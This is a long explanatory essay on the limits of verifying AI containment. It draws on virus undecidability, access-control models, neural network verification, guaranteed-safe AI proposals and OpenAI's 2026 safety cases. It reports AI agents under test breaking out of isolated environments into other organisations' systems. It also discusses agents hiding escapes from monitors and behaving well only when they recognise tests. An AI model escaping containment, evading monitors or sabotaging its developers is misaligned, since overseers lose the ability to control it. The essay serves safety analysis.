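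Fonseca and colleagues note that bugs in verification tools matter even more if the programmer is an adversary. An AI that tries many ways to get a tool to report success might also exploit such a bug without intending to deceive. For example, it might discover that crashing IronFleet's proof-searching program made the tool approve anything. Developers could guard against this by rechecking every proof with a small, independent checker. They would also have to read the specification themselves, which is 4,900 lines long for seL4.

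## What computer security learned from undecidable problems

Few programs come with a proof like seL4's, so computer security mostly deals with unproved programs, some of them malicious. Two impossibility theorems in the field, one from 1976 and one from the 1980s, closely resemble Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem. Neither stopped people from defending computers, and the older one prompted research into systems simple enough to check.

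### A virus that consults its detector

A computer virus is a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no detector can read the text of any program and always determine correctly whether it is a virus:

1. Suppose a detector D takes the text of any program, always finishes, and is always right about whether the program is a virus.
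2. A programmer writes a program CV, for "contradictory virus", which runs D on CV's own text.
3. If D reports that CV is a virus, CV infects nothing. It is therefore not a virus, and D is wrong.
4. If D reports that CV is not a virus, CV infects another program. It is therefore a virus, and D is wrong again.

This is the program Contrary from the halting proof, with infection in place of halting. The construction is fairly realistic because a virus writer can often buy a copy of the detector.

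Cohen also argued that a detector can be built for any particular virus, but that a virus can be written to evade any particular detector. His sample virus writes 1234567 on the first line of each file it infects so that it can recognise the file later. A computer could refuse to run any file that begins with this line, but an attacker who knew about the check could change the mark to 123456.

In *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000), David Chess and Steve White of IBM showed that the optimistic half of this argument fails for some viruses that change as they spread. Each copy of their virus contains a test, which it runs on its own code. If the test returns "yes", the copy stops. Otherwise, the copy replaces the test with a randomly chosen program and spreads. The original's test always returns "no", but a later copy's test could be any program, including any detector written for this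 virus. That detector is wrong about the copy either way, because the copy stops without spreading if the detector classifies it as infected and spreads if the detector classifies it as clean.

Cohen's theorem leaves open whether every virus could have its own perfect detector. Chess and White showed that some viruses cannot, even if the detector's designers have the virus's complete code and the detector is allowed to mistake other viruses for that one.

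The result depends on allowing no false alarms. Only the test varies from copy to copy, so a detector could catch every copy by flagging all programs that contain the rest of the virus's code. Its false alarms would be programs that contain the virus but never release it, and nobody needs to run those. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, writes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless", because engineers can redefine the problem and look for solutions that work well in practice.

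### Whether a right can leak

An operating system has to keep track of who may do what to which files. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents this as a table. Each user or running program has a row, everything they might have rights over has a column, and each cell lists the rights. In one example, Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and gives Joe the right to execute Code and read Data.

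The table changes only through a fixed set of commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if so, makes a short series of changes, such as adding a right or creating a new user. Before giving Joe a right, Sam might want to know whether someone he doesn't trust could later get it. Harrison and colleagues call it a leak when a command puts a right into a cell that lacked it. They prove that no algorithm can determine, for every set of commands and every starting table, whether some sequence of commands could leak a given right.

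Their proof uses the table to imitate a Turing machine:

- Each square of the machine's tape becomes a user, and each user owns the next one, which keeps the squares in order.
- The symbol on a square becomes a right that this user has over itself. The machine's current state becomes another such right, which belongs to the user at the machine's position on the tape.
- Each of the machine's rules becomes a command that removes the old symbol and state and enters the new ones.
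- When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another user.

The right that represents the machine's final state appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that predicted every leak would therefore solve the halting problem.

No command in this model contains a loop or does general calculation. The system is universal because people can use the commands any number of times, much as an AI agent can carry out an unlimited calculation through a series of short steps. Restricting each step is therefore not enough to make the whole system easy to analyse.

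Harrison and colleagues also describe how to build one fixed system in which no algorithm can predict leaks for every starting table. This matches HaltHarm, whose code is fixed while its input varies. Their construction ties leaks directly to halting, a step Alfonseca and colleagues leave out when they apply their theorem to a particular superintelligence.

If the commands can't create new users or files, it becomes decidable whether a leak can happen. But the general problem is still as hard as any that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, so it probably takes exponential time. Limiting the size of the table therefore helps about as little as limiting a computer's memory did.

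Harrison and colleagues themselves warned against misreading the theorem, writing that it "should not dampen the spirits" of people verifying operating systems, who would simply have to consider restricted or individual cases. CSER made much the same point about AI 45 years later.

They also knew what a useful partial solution would look like. A grammar is ambiguous if it allows some text to be read in two ways, and no algorithm can recognise every ambiguous grammar. But a standard test proves many grammars unambiguous and leaves the others unsettled, and most programming languages have grammars that pass. Harrison and colleagues wanted a similar test for access control but couldn't find one. Their only positive result covered systems in which each command makes a single change, which they considered unrealistic. (Even this needed repair. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman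 Revisited*, found that the proof of how hard such systems are to check relied on a false assumption, and supplied a corrected one.)

Small differences in design can decide whether leaks are predictable. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* describes later work by Harrison and Ruzzo on systems in which nobody can delete anything. An algorithm can predict every leak in these systems if each command checks for only one right, but no algorithm can do so if commands can check for two.

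### Access rules that a program can check quickly

Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, took a different approach, which was to fix the rules and analyse only those. According to Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, researchers developed this take-grant model in response to the undecidability result. It has four rules:

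- **Take.** Someone with the take right over another user can acquire any right that user has.
- **Grant.** Someone with the grant right over another user can give that user any right they have themselves.
- **Create.** A user can create a new user or file, with any rights over it.
- **Remove.** A user can give up rights.

Rights can sometimes travel in unexpected directions. Suppose Ann can read a file and has the take right over Ben, who has no rights over Ann. If they cooperate, Ben can still get access to the file:

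1. Ben creates a new object, N, with take and grant rights over it.
2. Ann takes Ben's grant right over N.
3. Ann grants N the right to read the file.
4. Ben takes that right from N.

It therefore doesn't matter which of two cooperating users has the take or grant right over the other. If a system contains only users, a user can obtain a right exactly when a chain of take or grant links connects that user to someone who already has it. The four rules cannot connect two groups that start out separate, because taking and granting only add links between users who are already connected, and a new user is connected only to its creator. So a checker can ignore everything users might create later and look for a chain in the starting arrangement.

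Passive objects such as files make the conditions more complicated. Bishop notes that the time needed to check the conditions still grows only in proportion to the size of the system, even though users can create any number of new objects. Snyder extended the analysis to theft, in which someone obtains a right that no original owner grants, and worked out how many users would have to conspire to pass a right on. Bishop extended it to the spread of information, because a person who can read a file can show its contents to a colleague without passing on the right to read it.

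This is good evidence for CSER's suggestion that engineers can avoid an undecidable question by designing the system differently. The take-grant model avoids one while still allowing unlimited creation and a great deal of sharing. But it gives an answer for only one set of rules, and an operating system with other rules needs its own analysis. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis, concludes that researchers can use an extended version of the model to find security flaws in existing systems. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* describes later models that researchers used to explore the boundary between the decidable and undecidable cases.

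The model also covers only who could obtain a right. If a hospital's AI needs the right to change prescriptions, no analysis of this kind can determine whether the AI will prescribe the wrong drug.

### Defences that don't need a perfect detector

Antivirus programs traditionally look for suspicious behaviour and for signatures, which are patterns from known viruses, like the line 1234567. Cohen suggested in 1984 that people might accept false alarms and some missed viruses in return for catching many others.

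Testing organisations such as AV-TEST and AV-Comparatives regularly report that leading antivirus products block more than 99 per cent of the malicious programs in their samples. But the samples can include only malicious programs that somebody has already found. A detector with a high score can also make many mistakes. Suppose it catches 99 per cent of malicious files and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of clean ones. If a company checks a million files, 100 of them malicious, the detector will catch 99, miss one, and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so about ten in every eleven alarms will be false.

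Other defences don't need to determine whether a program is a virus. A computer can refuse to run anything that isn't on a list of permitted programs. With code signing, it checks a cryptographic signature that shows who published the program and that nobody has altered it since. Changing a virus's code won't put it on the list or give it a valid signature.

Both defences rely on whoever approved the program, and a permitted program may run others. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, points out that data and programs are not fundamentally different, because a program can treat any data it receives as instructions. A list that permits a word processor may therefore also permit whatever the macros in its documents do.

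An approved program can also contain code its publisher never wrote. Cohen describes a design for a malicious compiler that adds a back door whenever it compiles the program that checks users' passwords. It also adds this behaviour to any new version of itself that it compiles. An honest company could use such a compiler and sign the result.

The limits of computation also help the defender here. The malicious compiler has to recognise the password program, but no algorithm can tell whether two arbitrary programs do the same thing. Cohen suggests writing a new password program and compiler so different from the old ones that the malicious compiler wouldn't recognise them in the time available. This might not work for long against an attacker who could understand programs as well as their authors do.

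Isolation gives the strongest guarantee of safety. According to Cohen, a virus can spread without limit only if users share information, recipients can pass that information on, and their computers can run it as a program. He concluded that isolation was the only policy anyone could then prove safe, but that people who wanted to benefit from each other's work would not accept it. Alfonseca and colleagues object to the Faraday cage for the same reason.

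Cohen considered compromises, such as a system that counts how many times information has passed between users and blocks it after a fixed number. To be cautious, the system would give each new file the highest count of anything that went into it, even if that input made no difference. More and more files would then become unavailable to people who could safely use them. Cohen argued that any practical policy of this kind tends towards isolation. This is a drawback of refusing whatever a checker can't prove safe, although he also suggested using testing and verification to restore trust in particular files.

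Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the rights it needs for its job. Cohen's experiments show what can happen when programs get more. In November 1983 he wrote a virus for a Unix computer in eight hours and hid it in a program that displayed diagrams. The virus could use all the rights of anyone who ran an infected program. It gave him complete control of the system in less than an hour in all five trials, and in less than five minutes in one of them. A program that displays diagrams doesn't need the right to change other programs, and without that right it couldn't have infected them.

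In 1984 Cohen demonstrated another virus on a computer whose security rules stopped secrets from flowing to people without clearance. The rules restricted the flow of information in only one direction, so the virus could move from a lower security level to a higher one without exploiting any mistake in the system. Even a perfect proof that the computer enforced its rules would not have ruled out such a virus.

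### An attacker who looks for the gaps

A detector's success on typical programs is a poor guide to how it will perform against an intelligent opponent. Suppose it misses one in every 10,000 variants of a virus. An attacker with a copy of the detector can generate variants, test them in private, and release only one that the detector misses. If each variant has the same independent chance of getting through, the probability that at least one of 50,000 will do so is 1 − 0.9999^50,000, or about 99.3 per cent.

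*Security Mindset*, a LessWrong essay by a specialist who had attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000, describes an organisation whose website the specialist tested every year. Each test found the same weakness, which let an attacker insert code into the site's pages. Every year the organisation added a filter for the latest attack, and the specialist found another attack that the filter missed. The correct solution was to change how the site displayed any text it received, so that browsers would never run that text as code.

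Undecidability guarantees that a detector which always answers will make some mistakes. These might be so rare that nobody would come across them by accident, but a superintelligence that wanted to escape could search for them, and it might be much better at this than human attackers, who already succeed often. This is the best argument against taking comfort in a low error rate, including the "arbitrarily small" one that Alfonseca and colleagues allow.

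The argument is far weaker against a tool that rejects every program it can't prove safe. Such a tool can err only by refusing safe programs, so an attacker couldn't get a harmful one past it, however many variants they tried. Given Cohen's contradictory virus, the tool would return "unknown" and the computer would refuse to run it. The virus might have been harmless if it had run, but blocking it wouldn't deprive anyone of a program they needed.

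An attacker would then have to look for mistakes in the trusted computing base, such as a gap in the specification or a bug like the one in the Linux verifier. Jones and colleagues warned in 1976 that even simple protection rules can interact in complex ways, and that informal arguments "often overlook subtleties that an adversary can exploit". Attackers could also benefit from false alarms, since people who see too many may start to override the tool.

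These weaknesses are serious, but defenders are in a better position than the organisation with the filters, because correcting the specification or the tool stops a whole kind of attack, while a new filter stops only the attacks it recognises. *Security Mindset* describes the same difference. Its author spent years looking for ways to make it impossible for developers to introduce a given kind of flaw, and found practical ones for roughly 80 per cent of the vulnerabilities in web applications. For example, one common kind of memory error disappeared from web applications when their developers lost direct access to memory.

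The 80 per cent is one specialist's estimate, and attackers can concentrate on the other 20 per cent. The author also guesses that few substantial programs could go a year without someone finding a security flaw if there were a million-dollar bounty open to anyone, and doubts that most AI researchers would accept restrictions like those on web developers.

### Whether the necessary proofs are impossible

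*Security Mindset* has a section headed "Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible", but the text makes the milder claim that the halting problem puts "a certain standard of formalism" out of reach and that developers should still seek the strongest assurance they can get. The author reports that development teams struggle even to test most of their code, which is far easier than proving it correct.

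In the discussion *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*, a commenter objected that the halting problem rules out only an analyser that always answers "secure" or "insecure". If the analyser may also answer "uncertain", the programmer can improve the code and submit it again. Program analysis supports this reply, which shows that the discussion's heading is wrong as a general claim.

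The essay's author largely conceded the point and proposed a narrower claim. No checker can reliably handle arbitrary specifications, but people can probably design systems that a program can check for the qualities they want, if someone can define those qualities formally. The commenter agreed. The author still held that some formal proofs are impossible, but accepted that software could have proofs of many, or even all, of the security properties people want.

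The commenter found it plausible that some proofs are impossible, for a reason unrelated to halting. After researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, the commenter tried to work out how to prove that a program doesn't leak information through side effects such as timing, and "got mostly nowhere". This is evidence that such proofs are difficult, but not that they are impossible. The commenter also thought Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability, was a more relevant obstacle to proofs about AI than the halting problem.

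By the end of the exchange, the author and the commenter disagreed mainly about priorities. The author thought that secure software might matter little against an AI able to exploit physics to escape, and that people might solve alignment first. The commenter worried about ordinary programming mistakes and expected better tools for proving programs correct to be essential.

### AI agents that reached real systems

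In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI had relied on an isolated test environment to contain the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests.

Bishop's distinction between safety and security helps explain these failures. He calls an abstract model safe if nobody in it can obtain a right or information they shouldn't have. A real system is secure only if it correctly implements a safe model. The model of an isolated computer is safe whatever programs the computer runs, because the model contains no route to the outside. The test environments were not secure, because the real systems included routes that the developers had not intended.

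Undecidability doesn't explain these incidents. Real isolation would have protected the other organisations whatever the agents did, so the developers didn't need to predict the agents' behaviour. Even a device that answered every halting question would have given them the wrong answer if they had asked it about an environment with no way out, because the real environment had one. The incidents do support the argument about intelligent opponents, because a capable agent can find a configuration mistake that its developers missed.

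Configuration mistakes are often much easier to check for than harmful intentions. Under fixed rules like those of the take-grant model, a program can quickly determine whether any chain of permissions leads from a test environment to the outside world. Its answer can be wrong if its list of connections is incomplete or inaccurate.

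## Defining harm and verifying a trained network

Theorem 1 assumes that its hypothetical checker has a perfect definition of harm, which no engineer has. The proof simply labels the harmful operation HarmHumans(). Without that label, containment becomes harder because harm must be defined, a problem unrelated to halting.

The theorem also treats a superintelligence as a program with readable instructions. Today's most capable AI systems are trained neural networks, which consist mostly of numbers that no person chose.

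### Proving that a system does X

A proof of safety needs a specification, and this leads to an objection that doesn't depend on computability:

1. Engineers can prove only that a system meets some precise specification X.
2. Whether a system that meets X is safe is a separate question.
3. To prove that X is safe, they would need a precise definition of safety, Y.
4. Someone can ask of Y what they asked of X, so at some point people have to accept a definition without proof.

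Asking the AI to prove that X is safe doesn't help, because its proof would need a definition too.

This circularity is harmless when people have good evidence for the last definition. Suppose engineers prove that a drug pump never delivers more than 10 milligrams a day. The proof doesn't show that 10 milligrams is safe, but clinical trials can. The limit is also simple enough for a doctor to read and question.

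"Does not harm humans" is much harder to define. Suppose an AI designs a vaccine that saves a million lives and causes a fatal reaction in a hundred people. Alfonseca and colleagues' function Harm returns TRUE if a run will harm humans, so, taken literally, it would require Control to block the vaccine. A better definition would compare the deaths with what would have happened without the vaccine. It would also need a way to weigh harms to different people, which is a dispute about values that a proof checker can't resolve.

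CSER's example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" avoids the problem of defining harm, because everyone agrees that printing a line is harmless. The objection doesn't weaken Theorem 1, but it means that a developer could avoid undecidability by verifying one carefully designed system and still prove the wrong property.

### Jilk's case against the language of certainty

Five years before the containment paper appeared in a journal, Jilk (2016) objected in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* to researchers' use of words such as "guarantee" and "prove" about general AI. He distinguished verification, checking whether an agent's actions obey a set of rules, from validation, checking whether obeying those rules leads to good outcomes.

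In each cycle, Jilk's agent chooses an action based on everything it has done and perceived so far, then receives a new perception. A history is the record of these actions and perceptions up to some point, and the rules are a set G of histories that count as Good. An agent passes verification if, after any history in G, its next action keeps the history in G whatever it perceives next.

Using Rice's theorem, Jilk argues that no algorithm can decide for every agent whether it passes. He requires that some histories are Good and some aren't, and that the rules are viable, meaning that a Good continuation is always available. The proof needs slightly more. Suppose the rule is that the agent must correctly call each coin toss before the coin lands. This rule is viable on Jilk's definition, because whichever way the coin lands, some call would have been right. But no agent can be sure of obeying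 it, so a checker that rejects every agent is always correct. Jilk's result holds if nothing that happens after an action affects whether that action was Good, and if at least one program can follow the rules.

Jilk calls his result unsurprising and accepts that people might still prove by hand that a particular agent obeys its rules. But they would need a new proof after every change to the code, and if the agent learned from experience, the proof would have to cover everything it could learn.

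He therefore considers a run-time monitor, which he calls a deontological governor. It allows the agent's proposed action only if the action is Good, and otherwise substitutes a Good one. Engineers would have to verify the governor only once, even if the agent kept learning, but they would have to revise its rules if they changed the agent's sensors or the equipment the agent controlled.

The problem becomes undecidable again if the agent can build a successor. The rules would have to forbid the agent from creating any agent that breaks them, and no algorithm can recognise all such agents. Engineers could require every successor to run under the same governor, but then every successor would need the same kinds of input and output as the original agent. Jilk also doubts whether a program could always tell that the agent had installed the governor properly.

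Choosing G is the hardest part, because a robot's governor deals with motor commands, while people care about whether anyone gets hurt. Someone would have to work out which sequences of commands lead to an injury in which circumstances, which requires a model of physics and human behavior. Jilk thinks such models will never be complete enough for a guarantee.

Some designers verify only the part of an agent that reasons in abstract terms, with rules such as "never kill a human". Jilk illustrates the weakness of this approach with an extreme case. Suppose one component of an agent outputs either G, for "choose a Good action", or B, for "choose a Bad action". Engineers can easily prove that it always outputs G. The agent then has provably good intentions, but its behaviour depends entirely on what its other components do with that output. A realistic design has a similar gap. If its rule lists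 ways of killing, the list will be incomplete, and if the rule forbids causing a death, someone has to define "cause".

Jilk concludes that researchers should stop talking as if they could prove that a general AI's outcomes will be good. His argument supports this and, unlike Theorem 1, would apply even to an agent whose every action people could predict. It is less convincing as a reason to avoid the language of proof altogether. The proof that programs running on seL4 can't change data without permission is a real proof, provided its assumptions hold. Developers can use the word "proof" accurately if they say which property they have proved and what they assumed.

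### Verifying a very small network

A trained network is hard to verify even when the property to be proved is defined exactly. The researchers who verified the seL4 kernel also designed it, so they could work out which invariants kept it correct. Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers it uses in its calculations, until its outputs score well. Nobody writes down why the resulting network works, so a proof has to start from the parameters.

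Researchers have often studied local robustness. A network is locally robust around an input if it gives the same label to every input within a distance e of it. For an image classifier, this could mean that no slight change to the pixels in a particular image of a stop sign makes the network label it a speed limit sign.

The following network has one input, x, and two neurons. Each neuron uses a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

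- The first neuron computes a = ReLU(x).
- The second neuron computes b = ReLU(x − 1).
- The score is a − b − 0.5, and the label is "stop sign" if the score is above 0.

When x is 2, a is 2 and b is 1, so the score is 0.5 and the label is "stop sign". To check robustness for e = 0.2, a tool can use intervals, as Astrée does. The input lies in [1.8, 2.2], so a lies in [1.8, 2.2] and b in [0.8, 1.2]. The score is therefore at least 1.8 − 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, which proves the label can't change.

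For e = 0.5, the same method gives a lower bound of −0.5, so the tool returns "unknown". This is a false alarm, like the one for the second pump program. It happens because the tool doesn't record that a and b rise together.

| Distance e | Lower bound from intervals | Actual lowest score | Can the label change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | No |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| 1.2 | −1.9 | 0.3 | No |
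| 1.6 | −2.7 | −0.1 | Yes |

An exact tool can avoid these false alarms by checking separately the cases where each neuron is on (positive output) or off (zero output). For e = 0.5, both neurons are always on, so the score is x − (x − 1) − 0.5, which is exactly 0.5. For e = 1.2, the second neuron may be off, in which case the score is x − 0.5, which is at least 0.3 because x is at least 0.8. If it is on, the score is again 0.5. The label is therefore safe for both values of e. For e = 1.6, the tool finds a real failure, since an input of 0.4 gives a score of −0.1.

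Each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases to check. With 300 such neurons, there could be 2^300 cases, or about 10^90.

### How the difficulty grows

No known method avoids this growth for every network. Agarwal relies on a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that verifying simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone who finds an input that breaks the property can quickly show that it does, but a fast method for finding such an input whenever one exists would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution. Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

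A simplified reduction shows where the difficulty comes from. Consider a logic puzzle with n variables, each true or false, and m conditions. Each condition lists three entries, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and at least one of them must hold. To turn the puzzle into a network:

1. Represent each variable by an input x between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
2. For each variable, use two ReLU neurons to compute the distance between x and 1/2. This reaches its maximum of 1/2 only if x is exactly 0 or 1.
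3. For each condition, add up its three entries, using x for "true" and 1 − x for "false". A ReLU neuron can cap this sum at 1, so the result reaches 1 only if the entries add up to at least 1.
4. Add all the results together to get the network's output.

The output can reach n/2 + m exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A tool that could always quickly verify that a network's output stays below some number could therefore quickly solve every puzzle of this kind.

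NP-completeness is a weaker obstacle than undecidability, because an exact search always finishes. Agarwal thinks NP-completeness is the limit that applies to deployed language models. Like the halting result, it applies to a general method that must handle every case, and it leaves open how hard a particular network is to verify. Developers can also train a network so that its interval bounds stay tight, though this usually makes the network somewhat less accurate.

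Katz and colleagues tested their tool on experimental networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons, and some checks took more than a day. Tools have improved greatly since then, and researchers compare them in an annual competition. The 2023 competition included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The tools had to verify only that limited changes to particular images wouldn't change the label. Kimi K2, an open language model released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGG-16.

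Larger tools wouldn't solve the specification problem. A network that labels every picture "stop sign" is perfectly robust but useless. For a language model, it isn't clear that similar inputs should produce similar outputs. The instructions "give the patient 10 milligrams" and "give the patient 100 milligrams" differ by one character, and a good medical assistant should respond to them very differently.

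### Proofs about what an AI produces

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose to control a powerful AI with chips that run a program only if it comes with a machine-checked proof that it obeys certain rules. The AI could supply the proof itself. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

Tegmark and Omohundro would apply such checks in many places. A terrorist group that wanted to release a virus might need an AI to design it, a machine to synthesise its DNA and drones to spread it. None of these would operate without a proof of safety. Omohundro answers the halting problem much as CSER does, by proposing that engineers design systems to be verifiable.

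*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, sets out a more general framework with three components:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what people don't know about those effects.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, which other people can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

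For the drug pump, the world model might include a rule that each milligram raises the drug's concentration in a patient's blood by 0.8 to 1.2 units. The specification might require the concentration to stay below 15 units. If the pump delivers at most 10 milligrams and the patient starts with none of the drug in their blood, the concentration can't exceed 12 units, so the verifier can prove that the pump is safe.

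This proof is about the patient's blood rather than just the pump, so it is much closer to what people want, but it relies on a claim about patients that may be false. A patient with failing kidneys might still have most of yesterday's dose in their blood, and a second dose could raise the concentration above 15.

In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop this kind of guarantee. Of the framework's parts, the verifier has benefited most clearly from recent progress in AI, since language models can now write many proofs. But most criticism of the proposals is about the world model, and better proof-writing doesn't show whether a world model is accurate.

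### Whether anyone can model the physical world well enough

Proofs apply to mathematical descriptions, and engineers rarely have an exact description of a physical system. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally checked part of the computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. Their proof ruled out certain design errors, but it didn't show that the rover would land safely, because that also depended on the atmosphere, the parachute and the ground. Driverless cars likewise come with no proof that they won't crash, though one would be worth a lot of money.

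Biology is harder still, because proving that an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmless might require predicting what a virus made from it would do inside a human body. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, and they chose an artificially simple bacterial cell to make this possible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and an illness can last for years. The prediction would also require data about the person. When scientists at Google mapped one cubic millimetre of a human brain, about a millionth of the whole, the map took up 1.4 million gigabytes.

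The AI safety researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He compares what these proofs would require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and points out that nobody knows what much of the RNA in the human body does. He broadly favours using AI to write formally verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

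Defenders of the proposals reply that they never meant to simulate whole bodies. To prove that a DNA synthesiser will never make any sequence on a list of known pathogens, its designers would need to reason only about the machine and the list. This is the best reply to the biological objection, because the machine's task is narrow and its designers can keep it simple. But the machine could still make a dangerous virus that isn't on the list, and a superintelligence might be able to design one.

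They also argue that physicists already have a complete set of laws for everyday conditions, which engineers turn into reliable rules for materials, fluids and circuits. Such rules exist for many machines, and they are why people can trust bridges. But knowing the laws doesn't make it practical to calculate what they imply for a human body, or supply the measurements the calculation needs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts in a footnote that such measurements are needed. Whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

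Another defence wrongly cites Gödel's completeness theorem to claim that if a system has a safety property, a formal proof of it exists. The theorem guarantees a proof from a set of axioms only for statements that are true in every structure satisfying those axioms. A fact about one system may not meet that condition. For example, if the ZF axioms are consistent, a machine that searches for a contradiction in them never halts, but this is not true in every structure that satisfies them.

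Even a perfect proof about a design doesn't show that the machine as built matches it. A manufacturer might have made a mistake or hidden a back door, so somebody has to inspect the machine. Chatbot users can't see which program the remote server is running. Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware could help by checking the program before running it, but people would still have to trust the hardware's maker.

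Advanced AI might eventually build better world models than people can. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that an AI could also turn what it has learned into readable code, which people could verify. They concede that this may require an AI about as capable as a person. In that case, the method might become available only after developers had built the kind of machine it was meant to control.

### What developers offer in place of a proof

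In 2026 OpenAI turned to safety cases, which are common in aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, open to challenge and defence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular context. This is a much more modest claim than the one Control has to establish, because it requires only acceptable safety and only in that context.

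On 28 September, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI published guidelines for its own safety cases. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.) OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour can emerge each time models become more capable.

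The guidelines cover three technical subjects: alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training includes removing faulty tasks that a model could complete by cheating. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the later use of a model inside or outside the company. It also reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, since a model that does could behave well only during tests.

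OpenAI also wants people to look for weaknesses in the argument. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese report on the guidelines, the review works as follows:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another employee writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
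4. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI activates a plan to pause every affected run.

The last step shows how a safety case differs from a theorem. A valid proof remains valid whatever people discover later, even if, as with Spectre, it turns out not to describe the real machine. In a safety case, the evidence only makes the conclusion more or less likely, so the system could be dangerous even if every statement in the case were true. For example, it might go through a thousand tests without escaping and then escape in the next one.

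A safety case can still include theorems. Developers could cite the seL4 proof as evidence that an AI can't alter its monitor, then use inspections and tests to support the proof's assumptions about the hardware. A safety case suits a whole AI system better than a proof alone because it can cover the parts that nobody can specify exactly. But this means reviewers have to judge how strong the evidence is, and no program can check that judgement step by step.

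Evidence about several safeguards can look stronger than it is if their failures are related. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100 chance of escaping its test environment, and a monitor misses 1 in 100 escapes. If these failures are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 1 in 10,000. But an agent clever enough to escape may also be clever enough to hide it. If the monitor misses half of such an agent's escapes, the chance is 1 in 200. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) explains that the company uses several layers of protection so that others can help if one fails. It draws the lesson from Hugging Face that developers shouldn't rely on isolated test environments alone. It also reports that OpenAI has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before its public release.

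Outside assessors have begun to test some of the claims. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims about whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against the company's intentions:

- Training didn't reward such behaviour.
- Demanding tests don't provoke it.
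- The models haven't attempted it while employees were using them.
- If a model did reason about it, OpenAI would be able to detect this.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a record with no known attempts would mean little if OpenAI couldn't detect secret sabotage. The assessors may publish unfavourable findings, although OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised when he said they would have the same access as employees.

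In thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the same commentator doubts that the guidelines themselves would be enough but thinks they would be far better than existing practice if OpenAI followed them fully. This seems fair. People who write arguments from evidence usually want the project to continue, and the rules for dissent and vetoes address that weakness. But OpenAI still writes the case, and its leaders decide whether to accept it.

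On 30 November OpenAI went further and proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Developers could meet that standard without proving anything about what the model will do.
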